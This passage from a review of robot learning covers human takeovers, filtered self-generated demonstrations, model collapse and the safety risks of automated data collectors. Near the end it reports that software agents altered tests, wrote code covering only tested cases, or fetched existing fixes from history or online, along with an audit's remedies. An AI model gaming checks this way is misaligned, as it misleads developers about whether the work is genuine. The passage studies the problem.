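The gains from takeovers were smaller in simulation. On robomimic's Square task with 40 episodes, cloning an expert policy gave 51% and takeovers by the same expert gave 57%. A program stood in for the human operator and had the expert take over whenever the expert's action differed from the learner's by more than a set amount. The program checked every action without lapses or delay, and it judged each action separately.

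### When people take over

The weighting methods depend on similar assumptions. They work best if people take over promptly, do so because the policy's current action is bad, and then act close to optimally.

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar et al., 2026) checked these assumptions against recordings of real supervisors. Eight people familiar with remote control each watched a simulated robot learn three tasks. This gave 24 runs and about 200,000 recorded steps, about 40,000 of them under human control. The researchers also trained a reference policy for each task and a network that estimates the value of any state or action. With a reward of 1 for success and a discount of 1% per step, a state $d$ steps from success has a value of about $0.99^d$.

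By this measure, the robot's actions at takeovers were hardly worse than its actions at other times. Takeovers differed in that the value had levelled off or dropped over the preceding steps. People seemed to respond to a lack of progress over time rather than to a single bad action.

Discounting makes this less surprising. An action that wastes one step lowers the value by only 1%, so a robot that hovers uselessly above a can looks almost optimal at every moment, but a person who has watched it hover for several seconds easily sees the problem. The study's protocol also describes participants as stepping in when they judged the robot to be failing or making too little progress. If participants were told to do this, the finding partly reflects that instruction.

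Teegavarapu and colleagues turned the finding into a rule that makes a takeover more likely when

$$V(s_t)-V(s_{t-k})<\delta$$

where $V$ is the estimated value. The best fit to the human data was $k=9$ steps and $\delta=-0.158$. The threshold is negative, so a plateau doesn't count. If the estimates follow the formula above, a robot 50 steps from success would have to fall back to about 80 steps from it within nine steps. That is more like dropping the can than hovering over it, so the fitted rule mostly detects setbacks that have already happened.

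On recordings held back for testing, the rule based on recent progress caught 61% of the human interventions, but only 17.5% of its alarms were correct. A rule based on the quality of the current action caught 45%, and 11% of its alarms were correct. Recent progress predicts interventions better, but most of what makes a person step in at a given moment is still unexplained.

The choice of rule matters because many researchers use simulated supervisors to compare training methods. Teegavarapu and colleagues tested six methods with four real supervisors and then with simulated ones. Simulated supervisors using the team's progress rule produced the same ranking as the real supervisors, while the action-based rule favoured HG-DAgger. Two of the six methods were the team's own, so an independent replication would be useful, but the result casts doubt on rankings based only on an ideal simulated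 operator.

The finding partly supports Sirius's approach. If progress faltered over a whole stretch, it makes sense to discard the stretch rather than look for a single faulty step. The length of the stretch is harder to justify. Liu and colleagues chose 15 steps because their operator took about two seconds to react. On the peg robot, which receives 15 commands a second, two seconds would be 30 steps, and a slower operator would need a longer window. Too short a window leaves mistakes in the data as ordinary autonomous steps, but extending it too far removes good steps.

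### A model of the decision to step in

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model the operator's decision explicitly instead of assigning fixed weights. In their model, the operator has an action $a^h$ in mind and a rough idea $\hat\pi$ of what the robot will do next. The probability of a takeover in state $s$ is

$$P(\text{takeover}\mid s,a^h)=\Phi\Big(Q(s,a^h)-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\hat\pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big]-c\Big)$$

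where $Q$ is the value of an action, $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $c$ is the effort of taking over. A person is more likely to step in when a glass jar is at stake than a plastic one, because the gap between a good action and a bad one is larger.

Because $Q$ is not known in advance, Korkmaz and Bıyık use a policy network in its place. They can do this because they assume that a person chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q}$, which makes the difference between two actions' values equal to the difference between their log probabilities. They train the policy network to copy the corrections, and train it jointly with a second network for $\hat\pi$ so that the predicted takeovers match the recorded ones. The autonomous steps influence the policy as examples of when no takeover happened, whereas IWR and Sirius use them as actions to copy.

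On a real robot that had to put an octagonal block through a matching hole, Korkmaz and Bıyık's method, MILE, reached 80% success after four rounds of three episodes each, while HG-DAgger, IWR and Sirius barely improved. In a study with ten participants, MILE's model of when people step in predicted takeovers better than an ordinary neural network did. The simulated results are less convincing, because the simulated operators used the same model to decide when to step in that MILE then fitted to their behaviour.

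The model uses only information from the present moment and the few earlier readings in its input. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that people sometimes wait for the robot to fail in a recoverable way before taking control. The progress rule captures some of that delay, but Teegavarapu and colleagues compared their rule with a simpler action-based one, not with MILE, so their results are only indirect evidence against MILE.

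### How good the corrections are

The assumption that corrections are near-optimal had the least support in the study of the eight supervisors. The human action had a higher estimated value than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. Teegavarapu and colleagues also estimated the ratio of the time the robot would need to reach the goal after each action to the time it would need after the best available action. This ratio averaged 3.16 for corrections and 1.91 for ordinary human demonstrations. In 30.1% of the takeovers, the robot was further from success when the person returned control than when they took over.

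It makes sense that corrections are worse than demonstrations, because a demonstrator starts from a comfortable position and plans the whole movement, while a supervisor has to take control of a moving robot that is already in trouble. The participants also worked from two camera views with a spacemouse.

But the scores in this comparison come from a learned value function. A perfect one would fully account for the later benefits of a detour, but a learned one is reliable mainly around the states covered in its training, and a person who grasps the can from the other side may leave that region. In the study, people and the trained policies often used different solutions, such as left-side and right-side grasps, and both succeeded about 70% to 80% of the time. Some corrections that scored badly were probably sensible moves in another plan. The 30.1% figure depends on the same value function,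 but this problem affects it less than the step-by-step comparison because a whole correction has more time to produce a benefit.

A good correction can still harm training if it follows a different plan from the policy's. A learner that copies it with a weight of 2.5 receives conflicting actions for similar observations, much as it does when two operators with different habits record one dataset.

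### Corrections as hints

Teegavarapu and colleagues respond by treating a correction as a place worth exploring. Their method, Q-OIL, uses reinforcement learning, in which the policy improves by trial and error from a reward. Every step under human control earns a small bonus $b$ in addition to the task reward $r$. The policy then tries actions like the person's more often but keeps them only if they lead to success.

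A simple bonus for each step of a human correction would backfire. Reinforcement learning passes value backwards from each state to the actions that led there, so the bonus would also raise the value of the mistakes that provoked the takeover, and the policy could learn to make them. With a bonus of 0.025 and a discount of 1% per step, a 20-step correction raises the value of the step before it by up to 0.46, compared with a reward of 1 for completing the task.

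Q-OIL therefore trains two value networks. One, $Q_{\text{task}}$, sees only the task reward. The other, which guides the policy, learns the target

$$r+b\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{human in control}]+\gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the policy's action there. The future part comes from the network without bonuses, so each bonus stays at its own step. As the policy improves and people step in less often, the bonuses become a smaller part of the data and their influence fades. A mild behaviour-cloning term on the corrections, with a weight of about 0.1, gives the policy some direction early on.

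Teegavarapu and colleagues compared Q-OIL with and without its bonus on two tasks with a two-armed robot. With the bonus, the robot put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 15 of 30 tests, and training took 17 takeovers. Without it, the robot never succeeded, and training took 36 takeovers. The robot poured coffee beans successfully in 7 of 10 tests with the bonus and 3 of 10 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Each figure comes from a single training run.

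In a simulation with artificial supervisors, most methods learned well when the corrections were perfect, and HG-DAgger was competitive. Q-OIL's lead was largest with the weakest supervisors, so a laboratory with skilled operators may lose little by copying them instead. Q-OIL also needs a success signal and a robot that keeps practising, so recorded takeovers alone are not enough to use it.

### What it means when nobody steps in

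Most steps in a supervised run pass without a takeover. HG-DAgger does not train on these steps, while IWR and Sirius train the policy to imitate them. Korkmaz and Bıyık take the lack of a takeover as a sign that the robot's actions were good enough, which is reasonable only if someone was watching.

MILE's formula gives a rough estimate of how strongly the lack of a takeover indicates that the robot's action was good. Suppose the effort $c$ of taking over is 1. The chance of a takeover is then 84% if the operator's own action would be better than the robot's by 2, and 16% if the two are equally good. Suppose these two cases are equally likely at first. If an attentive operator doesn't take over, the probability that the robot's action was as good as the operator's rises from 50% to 84%. It rises only to 61% if the operator is watching the robot half of the time, and stays at 50% if the operator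 has left the room.

Long periods without an intervention are also weaker evidence of approval than their length suggests. If an operator turns away for 20 seconds, perhaps to work on a puzzle as in Dass and colleagues' study, they miss every step in that period for the same reason, so 300 steps without an intervention aren't 300 separate approvals.

Even an attentive operator may let a clumsy movement pass because stepping in takes more effort than it would save. The lack of intervention then shows only that the movement was tolerable, and a learner that copies it will reproduce the clumsiness. What people tolerate probably varies with fatigue and with their trust in the robot, so a lack of intervention may indicate a different quality of movement early in a session than late in it.

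In other cases, the operator does take over, but only some time after the fault began. Sirius handles this delay by discarding the last two seconds before the takeover. A laboratory could measure the delay instead of guessing it, by inserting harmless faults at known moments and timing the response. The same test would show how often operators miss a fault altogether.

### Late takeovers on the road

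The faster a car is moving, the farther it travels while the driver reacts. The test drives in Kelly and colleagues' simulation started at 4 to 5 metres per second, with stationary cars roughly 30 metres apart. If a driver took the same two seconds to react as the operator of Liu's robot arm, a car at 5 metres per second would travel 10 metres before the driver responded, a third of the gap between obstacles. At a motorway speed of 30 metres per second, it would travel 60 metres. Kelly and colleagues state that HG-DAgger is unsuitable wherever the person can't quickly recognise and react to danger.

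A late takeover also changes what the learner copies. If the driver notices the stationary car late, the recorded correction is a hard swerve that starts close behind it. The earlier stretch, where a slight turn of the wheel would have been enough, contains only the policy's steering. HG-DAgger discards that stretch, while IWR trains the learner to copy it. Neither method provides an example of the slight turn, so unless the initial demonstrations include one, the policy may drive straight at the car and swerve at the last moment.

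Delay can also spoil a warning signal that Kelly and colleagues derive from takeovers. Their policy consists of several networks, and they measure its uncertainty by how much the networks' outputs differ. They record the uncertainty at every takeover and average the last quarter of the records to get a threshold. In simulation, policies had about 0.6 collisions per kilometre when they started in states below the threshold and about 7.5 when they started above it.

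This works if people take over just as the situation becomes unsafe. If the policy's doubt grows as the car approaches an obstacle, a driver who takes over late will do so at a higher level of doubt, which raises the threshold. Kelly and colleagues found that even a modest increase in the threshold made dangerous parts of the road count as safe.

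## Demonstrations a machine generates and a filter accepts

A laboratory can also remove the operator altogether and let a program decide which of the robot's attempts are worth copying. Mirchandani and colleagues call this autonomous imitation learning and give a general recipe:

1. A policy trained on human demonstrations makes its own attempts, and a filter keeps those that the success detector accepts.
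2. A new policy trains on a mixture of the human demonstrations and the accepted rollouts.
3. The new policy makes the next set of attempts, for as many rounds as the laboratory wants.

The simplest version, filtered behaviour cloning, stops after one round.

### How machine actions differ from human ones

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, introduced robomimic and recorded human and machine data for two of its tasks, lifting a cube and moving a can between bins. In one of the human datasets, six operators of varying skill recorded 50 demonstrations each. For the machine data, the team saved copies of reinforcement learning policies at intervals during training and recorded 300 attempts by each copy, so the data include attempts by clumsy early versions as well as skilled late ones.

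People's actions depend on what they did a moment ago and on the device in their hand, as well as on the current observation. Memory of earlier steps should therefore help a learner more with human data than with machine data, and on the can task it did. Memory raised success from 86.0% to 100% with the six operators' demonstrations, but only from 64.7% to 68.7% with the machine's. The smaller gain may arise because a learner with memory can infer from recent steps which copy of the policy is acting.

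The best training method also differed between the machine's data and the operators'. BCQ is an offline reinforcement learning method, meaning it learns from recorded attempts and their rewards, with no further practice on the robot. It did better than plain behaviour cloning on the machine's can data (75.3% against 64.7%) but worse on the six operators' can data (62.7% against 86.0%).

The machine data deliberately mixed good and bad policies, so none of this shows that machine demonstrations are worse. The rollouts in the recipe above are also a different kind of machine data, because they come from a network that learned from people. They can reproduce several people's habits, but the network chose every action from inputs that the next learner will also receive.

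### What a success filter adds

A learner that perfectly copied its own unfiltered rollouts would end up with the same policy, so any systematic improvement has to come from the filter. Suppose a policy approaches a hole from the left in half its attempts and from the right in the other half. The left approach works 80% of the time and the right one 20%. The policy succeeds in half its attempts, and 80% of those successes come from the left. A learner trained only on the successes goes left 80% of the time and succeeds in 68% of attempts. Two more rounds raise the success rate to 76% and then 79%, but it never exceeds 80%, because no accepted rollout contains anything better than the left approach.

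Filtering for success doesn't improve the trained policy when the successes were due to chance. In an insertion task, for example, the camera's resolution may be too low to show which side the hole is on, so the filter keeps only the attempts in which the policy guessed correctly. Every demonstration in the filtered set succeeds, but the images still don't show where the hole is, so a policy trained on them has to guess too and does no better.

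The filter also accepts or rejects a whole attempt based on its final state. If the robot drops the peg, picks it up again and inserts it, the drop goes into the dataset too. *Recursive Self-Improvement of Visuomotor Policies through Local Recovery Supervision* (2026) therefore separates accepting a rollout from choosing which of its steps to imitate.

### Easy starting positions

Let $\rho_0(s_0)$ be how often an attempt begins in state $s_0$, let $p(s_0)$ be the policy's chance of success from there, and let $\bar p$ be its overall success rate. The accepted rollouts then begin in $s_0$ with frequency

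$$\rho_{\mathrm{acc}}(s_0)=\rho_0(s_0)\,\frac{p(s_0)}{\bar p}$$

so the filter favours starting positions that the policy can already handle. Suppose the robot makes 100 attempts with the peg in the near half of the table and succeeds in 60, then makes 100 with the peg in the far half and succeeds in 15. The far half supplies only a fifth of the accepted demonstrations, although the policy needs most help there. The laboratory could insist on equal numbers, but it would take 400 attempts in the far half to get 60 successes. If the policy always fails in one corner, no number of attempts will produce a demonstration from it.

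Gao and colleagues warn that a collection of machine-generated, filtered demonstrations can keep growing without extending the policy's limits. They suggest dividing the robot's time between common situations, situations where the model is uncertain or inaccurate, and rare risks or new tasks. They also warn against programs that favour short tasks because success is easy to detect.

### Failures that pass the detector

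Detectors make mistakes, and the damage depends on how good the policy is. If a policy succeeds with probability $p$ and the detector is wrong with probability $e$ about successes and failures alike, the share of failures among the accepted rollouts is

$$\frac{(1-p)\,e}{(1-p)\,e+p\,(1-e)}$$

Suppose a policy succeeds in 30% of its attempts and the detector misjudges 15% of both successes and failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, the detector accepts 255 of the 300 successes and 105 of the 700 failures, so 29% of the accepted demonstrations are failures. That share falls to 4% if the policy succeeds 80% of the time and rises to 61% if it succeeds 10% of the time. Weaker policies have more to gain from new data, but a larger share of their accepted demonstrations are failures.

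The 30% and 15% come from a real task, in which Mirchandani and colleagues trained a robot to fold a sock in half. With 250 human demonstrations, the robot succeeded about 30% of the time. Hand-written rules for detecting success, based on the sock's shape and area, were wrong about 20% of the time. A network trained on 200 human demonstrations and about 700 hand-labelled rollouts was still wrong about 15% of the time. They don't report the network's errors separately for successes and failures.

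A real detector's errors are unlikely to be spread evenly over all failures. The robot often folded the sock twice, into a Z, which is hard to tell from a single fold without depth information. Suppose 30% of attempts end in a proper fold and 10% in a Z, and the detector accepts both and rejects everything else. A quarter of the accepted demonstrations are then Z-folds. A learner that copies them faithfully makes a proper fold 75% of the time and a Z the other 25%, but the detector accepts every attempt. More rounds won't remove Z-folds, rough handling or any other problem that the detector doesn't measure.

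### From socks to tape

Mirchandani and colleagues kept simplifying their real tasks until they could run the recipe without constant supervision. They gave up on the sock and tried hanging an oven mitt on a hook, because a few coloured pixels at the hook could show whether the mitt was there. But about once in 100 attempts the mitt got stuck under the hook or fell out of reach, so the team had to tie a string to it for the robot to pull it back.

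The team also suspects that handling gradually deformed the mitt, because a fixed policy's success rate fell significantly during 600 attempts in one day, then recovered after the mitt had been left unused for several hours. In a self-training experiment, these shifts in success rate could be mistaken for changes in the policy. The team settled on two rigid objects, a roll of tape to hang on a hook and a plastic nut to put on a peg.

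### What the autonomous data added

The main comparison covered those two real tasks and five simulated ones (robomimic's Square and four tasks from LIBERO). The whole study included more than 10,000 real-world trials and over 100 hours of autonomous collection. The table gives success rates, with the number of demonstrations or accepted rollouts in brackets.

| Task | Few human demonstrations | The same plus accepted rollouts | More human demonstrations |
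|---|---|---|---|
| Square nut on a peg (simulated) | 15.5% (10) | 16% (500) | 44.5% (50) |
| Soup can in a basket (simulated) | 16.5% (2) | 45.5% (100) | 54.5% (5) |
| Book in a caddy (simulated) | 40.5% (2) | 33% (100) | 51.5% (5) |
| Stacking bowls (simulated) | 50.5% (2) | 54% (100) | 83% (5) |
| Mug on a plate (simulated) | 58% (2) | 82.5% (100) | 79% (5) |
| Hanging tape (real) | 44% (20) | 46% (320) | 80% (50) |
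| Plastic nut on a peg (real) | 44% (50) | 64% (250) | 53% (100) |

On average, the rollouts raised success by 10 percentage points and the extra human demonstrations raised it by 25. The contrast was greatest on the tape task, where 30 more human demonstrations raised success by 36 points and more than ten times as many rollouts raised it by 2.

Mirchandani and colleagues conclude that a little extra human data repeatedly beats ten times as much autonomous data. That holds for five of the seven tasks. In the other two, with the mug and the plastic nut, the autonomous data did at least as well as the extra human demonstrations, although with 100 to 200 tests per policy neither difference is clear.

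Repeating the process usually improved performance once, and then it leveled off. In each round the team replaced the old rollouts with new ones, retrained from scratch, and drew half the training data from people. With five human demonstrations, the soup task went from 54.5% to 84% in the first round and then stayed at about 82%. Both real tasks improved in the first round and declined in the second. The exception was the soup task with only two human demonstrations, which rose from 16.5% to 78% over three rounds.

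The plateau fits the example of the left and right approaches, where most of the improvement came in the first round. Mirchandani and colleagues also suspect that rollouts add some variety to the states but make the actions less consistent. Changing the ratio of human to autonomous data made little difference, and giving more weight to unfamiliar states had mixed effects. Offline reinforcement learning on both successes and failures did no better than filtered behaviour cloning.

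New human demonstrations helped most when the team chose their starting positions from the policy's failures. Collecting more successes from the policy near those positions gave no extra benefit. Autonomous practice was therefore useful for finding where the policy needed improvement, even when training on its successes helped little.

Rollouts were more useful when the policy succeeded slightly outside its usual conditions. Adding 50 successful rollouts with a different roll to 50 human demonstrations of hanging tape raised success on that roll from 27% to 51%, without lowering success on the original. A filter that favours familiar starting positions doesn't prevent this kind of gain, but somebody has to change the scene to get it.

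Mirchandani and colleagues trained each policy from scratch on a single task, and they list both as limitations of the study. Counting demonstrations also ignores their cost. A robot can work overnight, so 300 rollouts may cost less than 30 demonstrations by a skilled operator, provided nobody has to stand by to intervene.

### Pretrained policies

Large policies already trained on many robots and tasks might make better use of their own successes. In *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL*, Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this with $\pi_0$, a pretrained model that acts on camera images and a written instruction. They compared equal amounts of three kinds of training data on 90 simulated LIBERO tasks.

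One of the three datasets contained the model's own successful rollouts, and another contained human demonstrations. For the third, the team froze the model and, for each task, used reinforcement learning to train a small network that corrected the model's actions. The model then acted alone for a random number of steps before the corrections began, so the data contained recoveries from positions the model had reached by itself.

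| Training data | Success with all 90 tasks in training | With 9 tasks in training: those tasks | With 9 tasks in training: the other 81 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own successes | 48.8% | 52.3% | 5.6% |
| Human demonstrations | 81.5% | 79.6% | 21.4% |
| Corrected rollouts | 87.1% | 94.1% | 24.4% |

The first row supports Mirchandani and colleagues' conclusion, because a model's own successes were far worse than human data even after pretraining. But the size of the gap is unreliable. When training included 27 tasks instead of 9, success on the trained tasks fell to 19.8% with the model's own rollouts, and a larger choice of tasks shouldn't hurt so much.

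The last row shows that machine data can be better than human data if the collector performs better than the learner. The correcting networks had already been trained with reinforcement learning and could solve the tasks almost every time. A comparison of equal datasets doesn't include the resources used to train those networks.

A test on a real arm suggests why the corrected rollouts helped. Xiao and colleagues started from a model trained on 200 human demonstrations and added 200 more demonstrations from one of three sources. The model then picked up a cube in 30 of 30 trials with corrected rollouts, 10 of 30 with more human demonstrations, and 16 of 30 with data from a reinforcement-learning policy trained without the model's guidance. The models trained on the other two sources often pushed the cube into a corner, where the gripper got stuck. Only the corrected rollouts included that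 corner, because only they began with the starting model's own mistakes. DAgger also works by training a model on corrections to its own mistakes.

Xiao and colleagues tested the models on ten longer tasks, with one human demonstration of each. Models trained on corrected rollouts from the 90 shorter tasks did better than those trained on the model's own successes, but still worse than those trained on human demonstrations.

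Other recent results are more favourable to autonomous practice. In *VLAW* (2026), filtered behaviour cloning on real rollouts improved a pretrained policy over two rounds. *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (2025) reports a larger effect in a simulated task. A policy trained on 10% of the human dataset, and then on its own practice that added 1% more episodes, clearly outperformed policies cloned from 20% and 80% of the dataset. A few more human demonstrations are therefore not always more useful than practice, though the experiment compares practice with cloning rather than two datasets under the same training method.

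*Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation* (2026) used a language-model agent that calls a policy for parts of a task. In simulation, a policy trained on selected rollouts from the combined system did as well as one trained on the same amount of the benchmark's expert demonstrations. The tests ran without the agent, so here too the system that collected the data had abilities that the learner lacked.

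Real robots still need human help when they practice. *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026) describes a six-hour run of 456 episodes in which the longest stretch without help lasted 48 minutes. People stepped in mainly when a failure left objects in positions that the training data covered poorly. The policy's success rate reached about 70%, but a vision-language model judged the attempts, so its errors also affect that figure.

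### Random moves around a LEGO brick

Hausdörfer, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning Where it Matters*, a study of precise assembly, that a collector doesn't have to be good at a task to produce useful data. In one of their tasks, a robot stacks one LEGO brick on another. A person guides the arm through the task once, including putting the brick back. The robot replays this movement until it comes close to the lower brick. From there it makes a random move 80% of the time and otherwise heads straight for the goal. A safety filter keeps it inside a small sphere during this phase.

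In two and a half hours, this scheme recorded 500 attempts, while an experienced operator recorded 100. The two datasets were similar in size, at 30,000 steps for the robot and 33,000 for the operator, but the robot collected its steps around the point of contact. Its data covered that region densely and evenly, while the operator's covered it sparsely.

How much this coverage helped depended entirely on the training method. The team tested each policy on the insertion and used ordinary pose estimation and motion planning for the rest of the task.

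| Data | Training method | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous, 80% random moves | Offline reinforcement learning | 94% |
| The 375 successes from the same data | Imitation | 20% |
| Autonomous, no random moves | Imitation | 84% |
| Autonomous, no random moves | Offline reinforcement learning | 20% |
| Operator | Offline reinforcement learning | 30% |

The success filter removed the failed attempts but kept the random moves inside the successful ones, so about four in five of the actions the imitation learner copied were noise. Reinforcement learning can use the same moves because it can use the reward to determine which ones brought the brick closer to its place. It also needs the variety they provide, and it did badly on the data without random moves.

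Hausdörfer and colleagues' 94% is therefore not evidence that imitating autonomous data works better than Mirchandani and colleagues found. The 84% is more relevant, but those demonstrations came from a scripted expert, a program that knew where the brick had to go. It had more exact information than the learner, which worked from a wrist camera and force readings.

It is less clear why offline reinforcement learning succeeded here after failing to help Mirchandani and colleagues, who suspected that they had too little data to learn values from images. Hausdörfer and colleagues compressed each image to 16 numbers and limited learning to the last part of the task. Random moves also show what different actions do in nearly the same state, while rollouts from a cloned policy mostly repeat what it already does.

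### Variations on human demonstrations

Another way to get more data is to alter human demonstrations by machine, as *MimicGen* (2023) does in simulation. A program cuts each demonstration into segments, such as grasping a peg and inserting it, and stores the gripper's movement relative to the object that matters in that segment. When the objects are in new places, the program shifts and rotates the segments to fit, then connects them. The robot carries out the resulting motion, and the program keeps the attempt only if the task succeeds.

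Let $T_O$ be the position and orientation of the hole in the original scene, $T_{O'}$ the same for the new scene, and $T_G$ a gripper pose from the demonstration, all written as transformation matrices. The new gripper pose is

$$T_{G'}=T_{O'}\,T_O^{-1}\,T_G$$

If the hole moves 5 cm to the right without turning, every pose in the insertion moves with it. If the hole turns 90 degrees, the whole approach turns too.

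The method produced more than 50,000 demonstrations from about 200 human ones. In one comparison, policies trained on 200 demonstrations generated from 10 human ones performed about as well as those trained on 200 human demonstrations. These results look much better than those for self-training because the movements near each object come from a person, so the copies don't contain the errors of a half-trained policy. Shifting the copies also provides starting positions that a policy's own successes tend to lack.

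Ten source demonstrations contain at most ten ways of doing the task, however many copies the program makes. Gao and colleagues advise users of such generators to check which strategies the data covers, which failures it lacks, and whether the controller matches the one on the robot. The success filter also causes the same bias as before. If shifted movements fail whenever the hole is near the edge of the robot's reach, the dataset will contain few holes there. The method also requires the objects' positions, which are easy to get in a simulator.

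The edited demonstrations of van Haastregt and colleagues are of the same kind, since they replay a person's grasp and insertion with an automatic movement in between. Hausdörfer and colleagues reuse a single demonstration only to bring the robot to where random exploration begins.

### Model collapse

Text and image generators have shown model collapse, the gradual loss of quality or variety when each generation of a model learns from the output of the one before. *Anchored or Drifting* (2026) summarises two of the main findings. Shumailov and colleagues showed that rare cases disappear from the data, and Alemohammad and colleagues showed that quality or variety declines when too little fresh real data enters each generation.

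Sampling alone can produce the effect. Suppose 2% of a policy's successful attempts approach the hole from behind. A set of 100 accepted rollouts then has a 13% chance of including none of these. If the next policy trains only on that set, it will have no example of the approach, and neither will any later policy. *ForTIFAI* (2025) adds that a model with limited capacity and data introduces its own errors, which later models learn and amplify.

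The number of rounds also affects how much variety is lost. If a program fits a bell curve to 100 samples, draws 100 new ones from it and repeats, the expected variance shrinks by 1% per round. The loss is 4% after four rounds, about as many as Mirchandani and colleagues ran, and 63% after 100. A success filter can narrow the data much faster than this, as it did with the left and right approaches, although in that case the narrowing improved the data. The filter may also discard approaches that fail in the usual scene but would work in an unusual one.

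Collapse is worst when each generation trains only on the previous one's output. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) describes a simple remedy, which is to keep some of the original human data. A short calculation shows how much this helps. Let $d_k$ be the distance between the policy's behaviour and the human data after round $k$, let $h$ be the human share of the training data, and let $\epsilon$ be the error that each round of training adds. Then, ignoring the filter,

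$$d_{k+1}\le(1-h)\,d_k+\epsilon$$

If $h$ is one half, as in Mirchandani and colleagues' experiments, the distance never exceeds $2\epsilon$. With a human share of 10% the bound is $10\epsilon$, and with no human data it grows by $\epsilon$ every round. But human data also pulls the policy back towards human habits that the filter would have removed.

*Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. This needn't contradict the remedy, since a model can stop improving without getting worse. The effect could explain plateaus like those in the soup task, but so could redundant rollouts and the bias towards easy starting positions, and the experiments don't separate these causes.

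Robot rollouts also differ from the synthetic data in these theories. A language model produces every word of its synthetic text, whereas a policy produces only the actions in a rollout. The images come from a real camera or a simulator, and physics determines whether the peg goes in. *Entropy-Reservoir Bregman Projection* (2025) attributes collapse to a training loop that no longer receives variety from an outside source. A robot laboratory has several such sources, but they don't replace one another. Resetting the scene supplies new starting positions, and the detector supplies information about outcomes. If the policy no longer approaches from behind, neither will restore that approach, but a person can demonstrate it again or a program can add random moves.

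New human demonstrations help the policy more than old ones because they can start from its latest failures and add examples of what it still gets wrong. Mixing the same ten demonstrations into every round keeps the policy from drifting away from them but adds no such examples.

Mirchandani and colleagues' results came closest to collapse on the Square task with 50 human demonstrations, where success fell from 44.5% to 35% over four rounds even though half the training data still came from humans. A drop of that size could arise by chance about one time in twenty. In the later rounds, the robot still moved the nut in nearly every attempt but often failed to fit it over the peg. Mirchandani and colleagues suspect that small variations in the actions build up from round to round and matter most during this step, which leaves the least room for error.

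## Safety risks of learning from automated collectors

The decline on the Square task was easy to notice, because the detector measured it. If a collector has a fault that the detector doesn't measure, the success rate can stay level or even rise while the fault passes to the learner. The argument for worrying about this has four premises:

1. The collector has a fault, meaning that it sometimes does something the robot's owner wouldn't want repeated.
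2. The acceptance test misses the fault, so the faulty behaviour enters the training data.
3. The learner copies it.
4. The evaluation before deployment doesn't expose it.

If all four conditions hold, the robot is deployed with a fault that nobody knows about. Some of the resulting risks have been observed in robot learning, some only in other settings such as language models, and some are supported only by argument.

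### Testing the premises

Automated collectors may make no more mistakes than people do, but their mistakes are more regular. If an automated assistant's estimate of a hole's position is 1 mm off, the same 1 mm error appears in every demonstration it helps to record. People's mistakes vary more, though a novice may well bump into things more often than a program does.

A laboratory can improve the acceptance test by checking more than the final state. Sha and colleagues' peg test, for example, already fails any attempt that exceeds the arm's force limit, wherever the peg ends up. Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, explains that such additions are necessary because a goal that describes only the final state can't require a robot to avoid a certain area on its way to a sofa. Temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as order and avoidance, can express that. But even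 a better test removes only the faults that someone has thought to specify and that the robot has a sensor to detect. Gao and colleagues point out that a closed gripper doesn't prove a secure grasp, and that a robot washing a cup needs a separate criterion for cleanliness.

Learners also don't copy everything. Suppose the recorded action is

$$a=a^*+b+\xi$$

where $a^*$ is the right action, $b$ is a constant error, and $\xi$ is a random error that averages zero. With plenty of data, a learner that minimises squared error learns $a^*+b$. The random errors cancel, which may be why the policies in the Maniformer team's detour experiment dropped more than half of the extra jerk. The constant error remains in full, and a program's errors are often constant.

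A learner that averages the demonstrated actions can remove a collector's occasional fault or make it more frequent. Suppose a collector presses with 10 newtons in nine attempts out of ten and with 40 newtons in the tenth, and nothing in the observations distinguishes these attempts. A learner trained with squared error presses with 13 newtons every time, while a policy that samples from the recorded actions presses with 40 newtons in one attempt out of ten. If the part breaks at 30 newtons, the averaging learner never breaks it. If the part breaks at 12 newtons, the averaging learner breaks it in every attempt, compared with one in ten for the collector.

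Evaluation can be much stricter than the acceptance test because it covers far fewer attempts. An engineer can watch each one, add force sensors and deliberately set up awkward situations. If a laboratory instead reuses its success detector, evaluation will miss the same faults that the acceptance test missed. A different test that also misses one fault in five, but independently of the first, would reduce the share of undetected faults from one in five to one in 25.

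Even a perfect test can miss a rare fault if it includes too few trials. If a fault occurs in 0.5% of attempts, there is only a 10% chance of seeing it in 20 trials, and it takes about 600 trials to raise that chance to 95%. In a fleet of 100 robots, each making 200 attempts a day, the same fault would occur about 100 times a day.

### Success by unsafe means

The door-opening recordings with a peak of 120 newtons show that a demonstration can succeed with far more force than necessary. Filtering for success may even increase the share of such attempts, because forceful methods sometimes work better. Suppose a policy presses hard in half its attempts and gently in the other half, succeeding 90% of the time with hard presses and 60% with gentle ones. Hard presses then make up 60% of the accepted attempts. If each new policy copies the accepted mixture, the share of hard presses reaches 88%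 after five rounds. The overall success rate rises from 75% to about 87% over the same period, so a laboratory that tracks only this rate sees steady improvement.

Software agents provide direct evidence that improper successes pass an acceptance test. These agents are language models that carry out tasks by issuing commands, and developers train them on records of successful attempts to fix bugs. According to *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the usual tests can check whether a fix works but not whether the agent produced it legitimately. An agent can find the original fix online, change the tests, or write code that handles only the cases the tests cover.

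*One to More, More to One* (2026) describes an audit of agents that had unrestricted access to their environment. Some searched the project's stored history for later versions that already contained the fix, and others looked for it on public hosting sites. A copied fix may be correct, in which case no test of the finished program would reject it. The remedy was to remove the later history from the agent's workspace, scan complete records for attempts to fetch the answer, and rerun each fix under tests that the agent couldn't tamper with.

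*The Verification Horizon* found that closing known loopholes in advance reduces the advantage of exploiting them, but it predicts that more capable agents will find others. The claim that a filter will select unsafe methods over several rounds is an argument by analogy when applied to robots, because they have fewer ways to look up an answer and can break things in more ways.

### One fault in every robot

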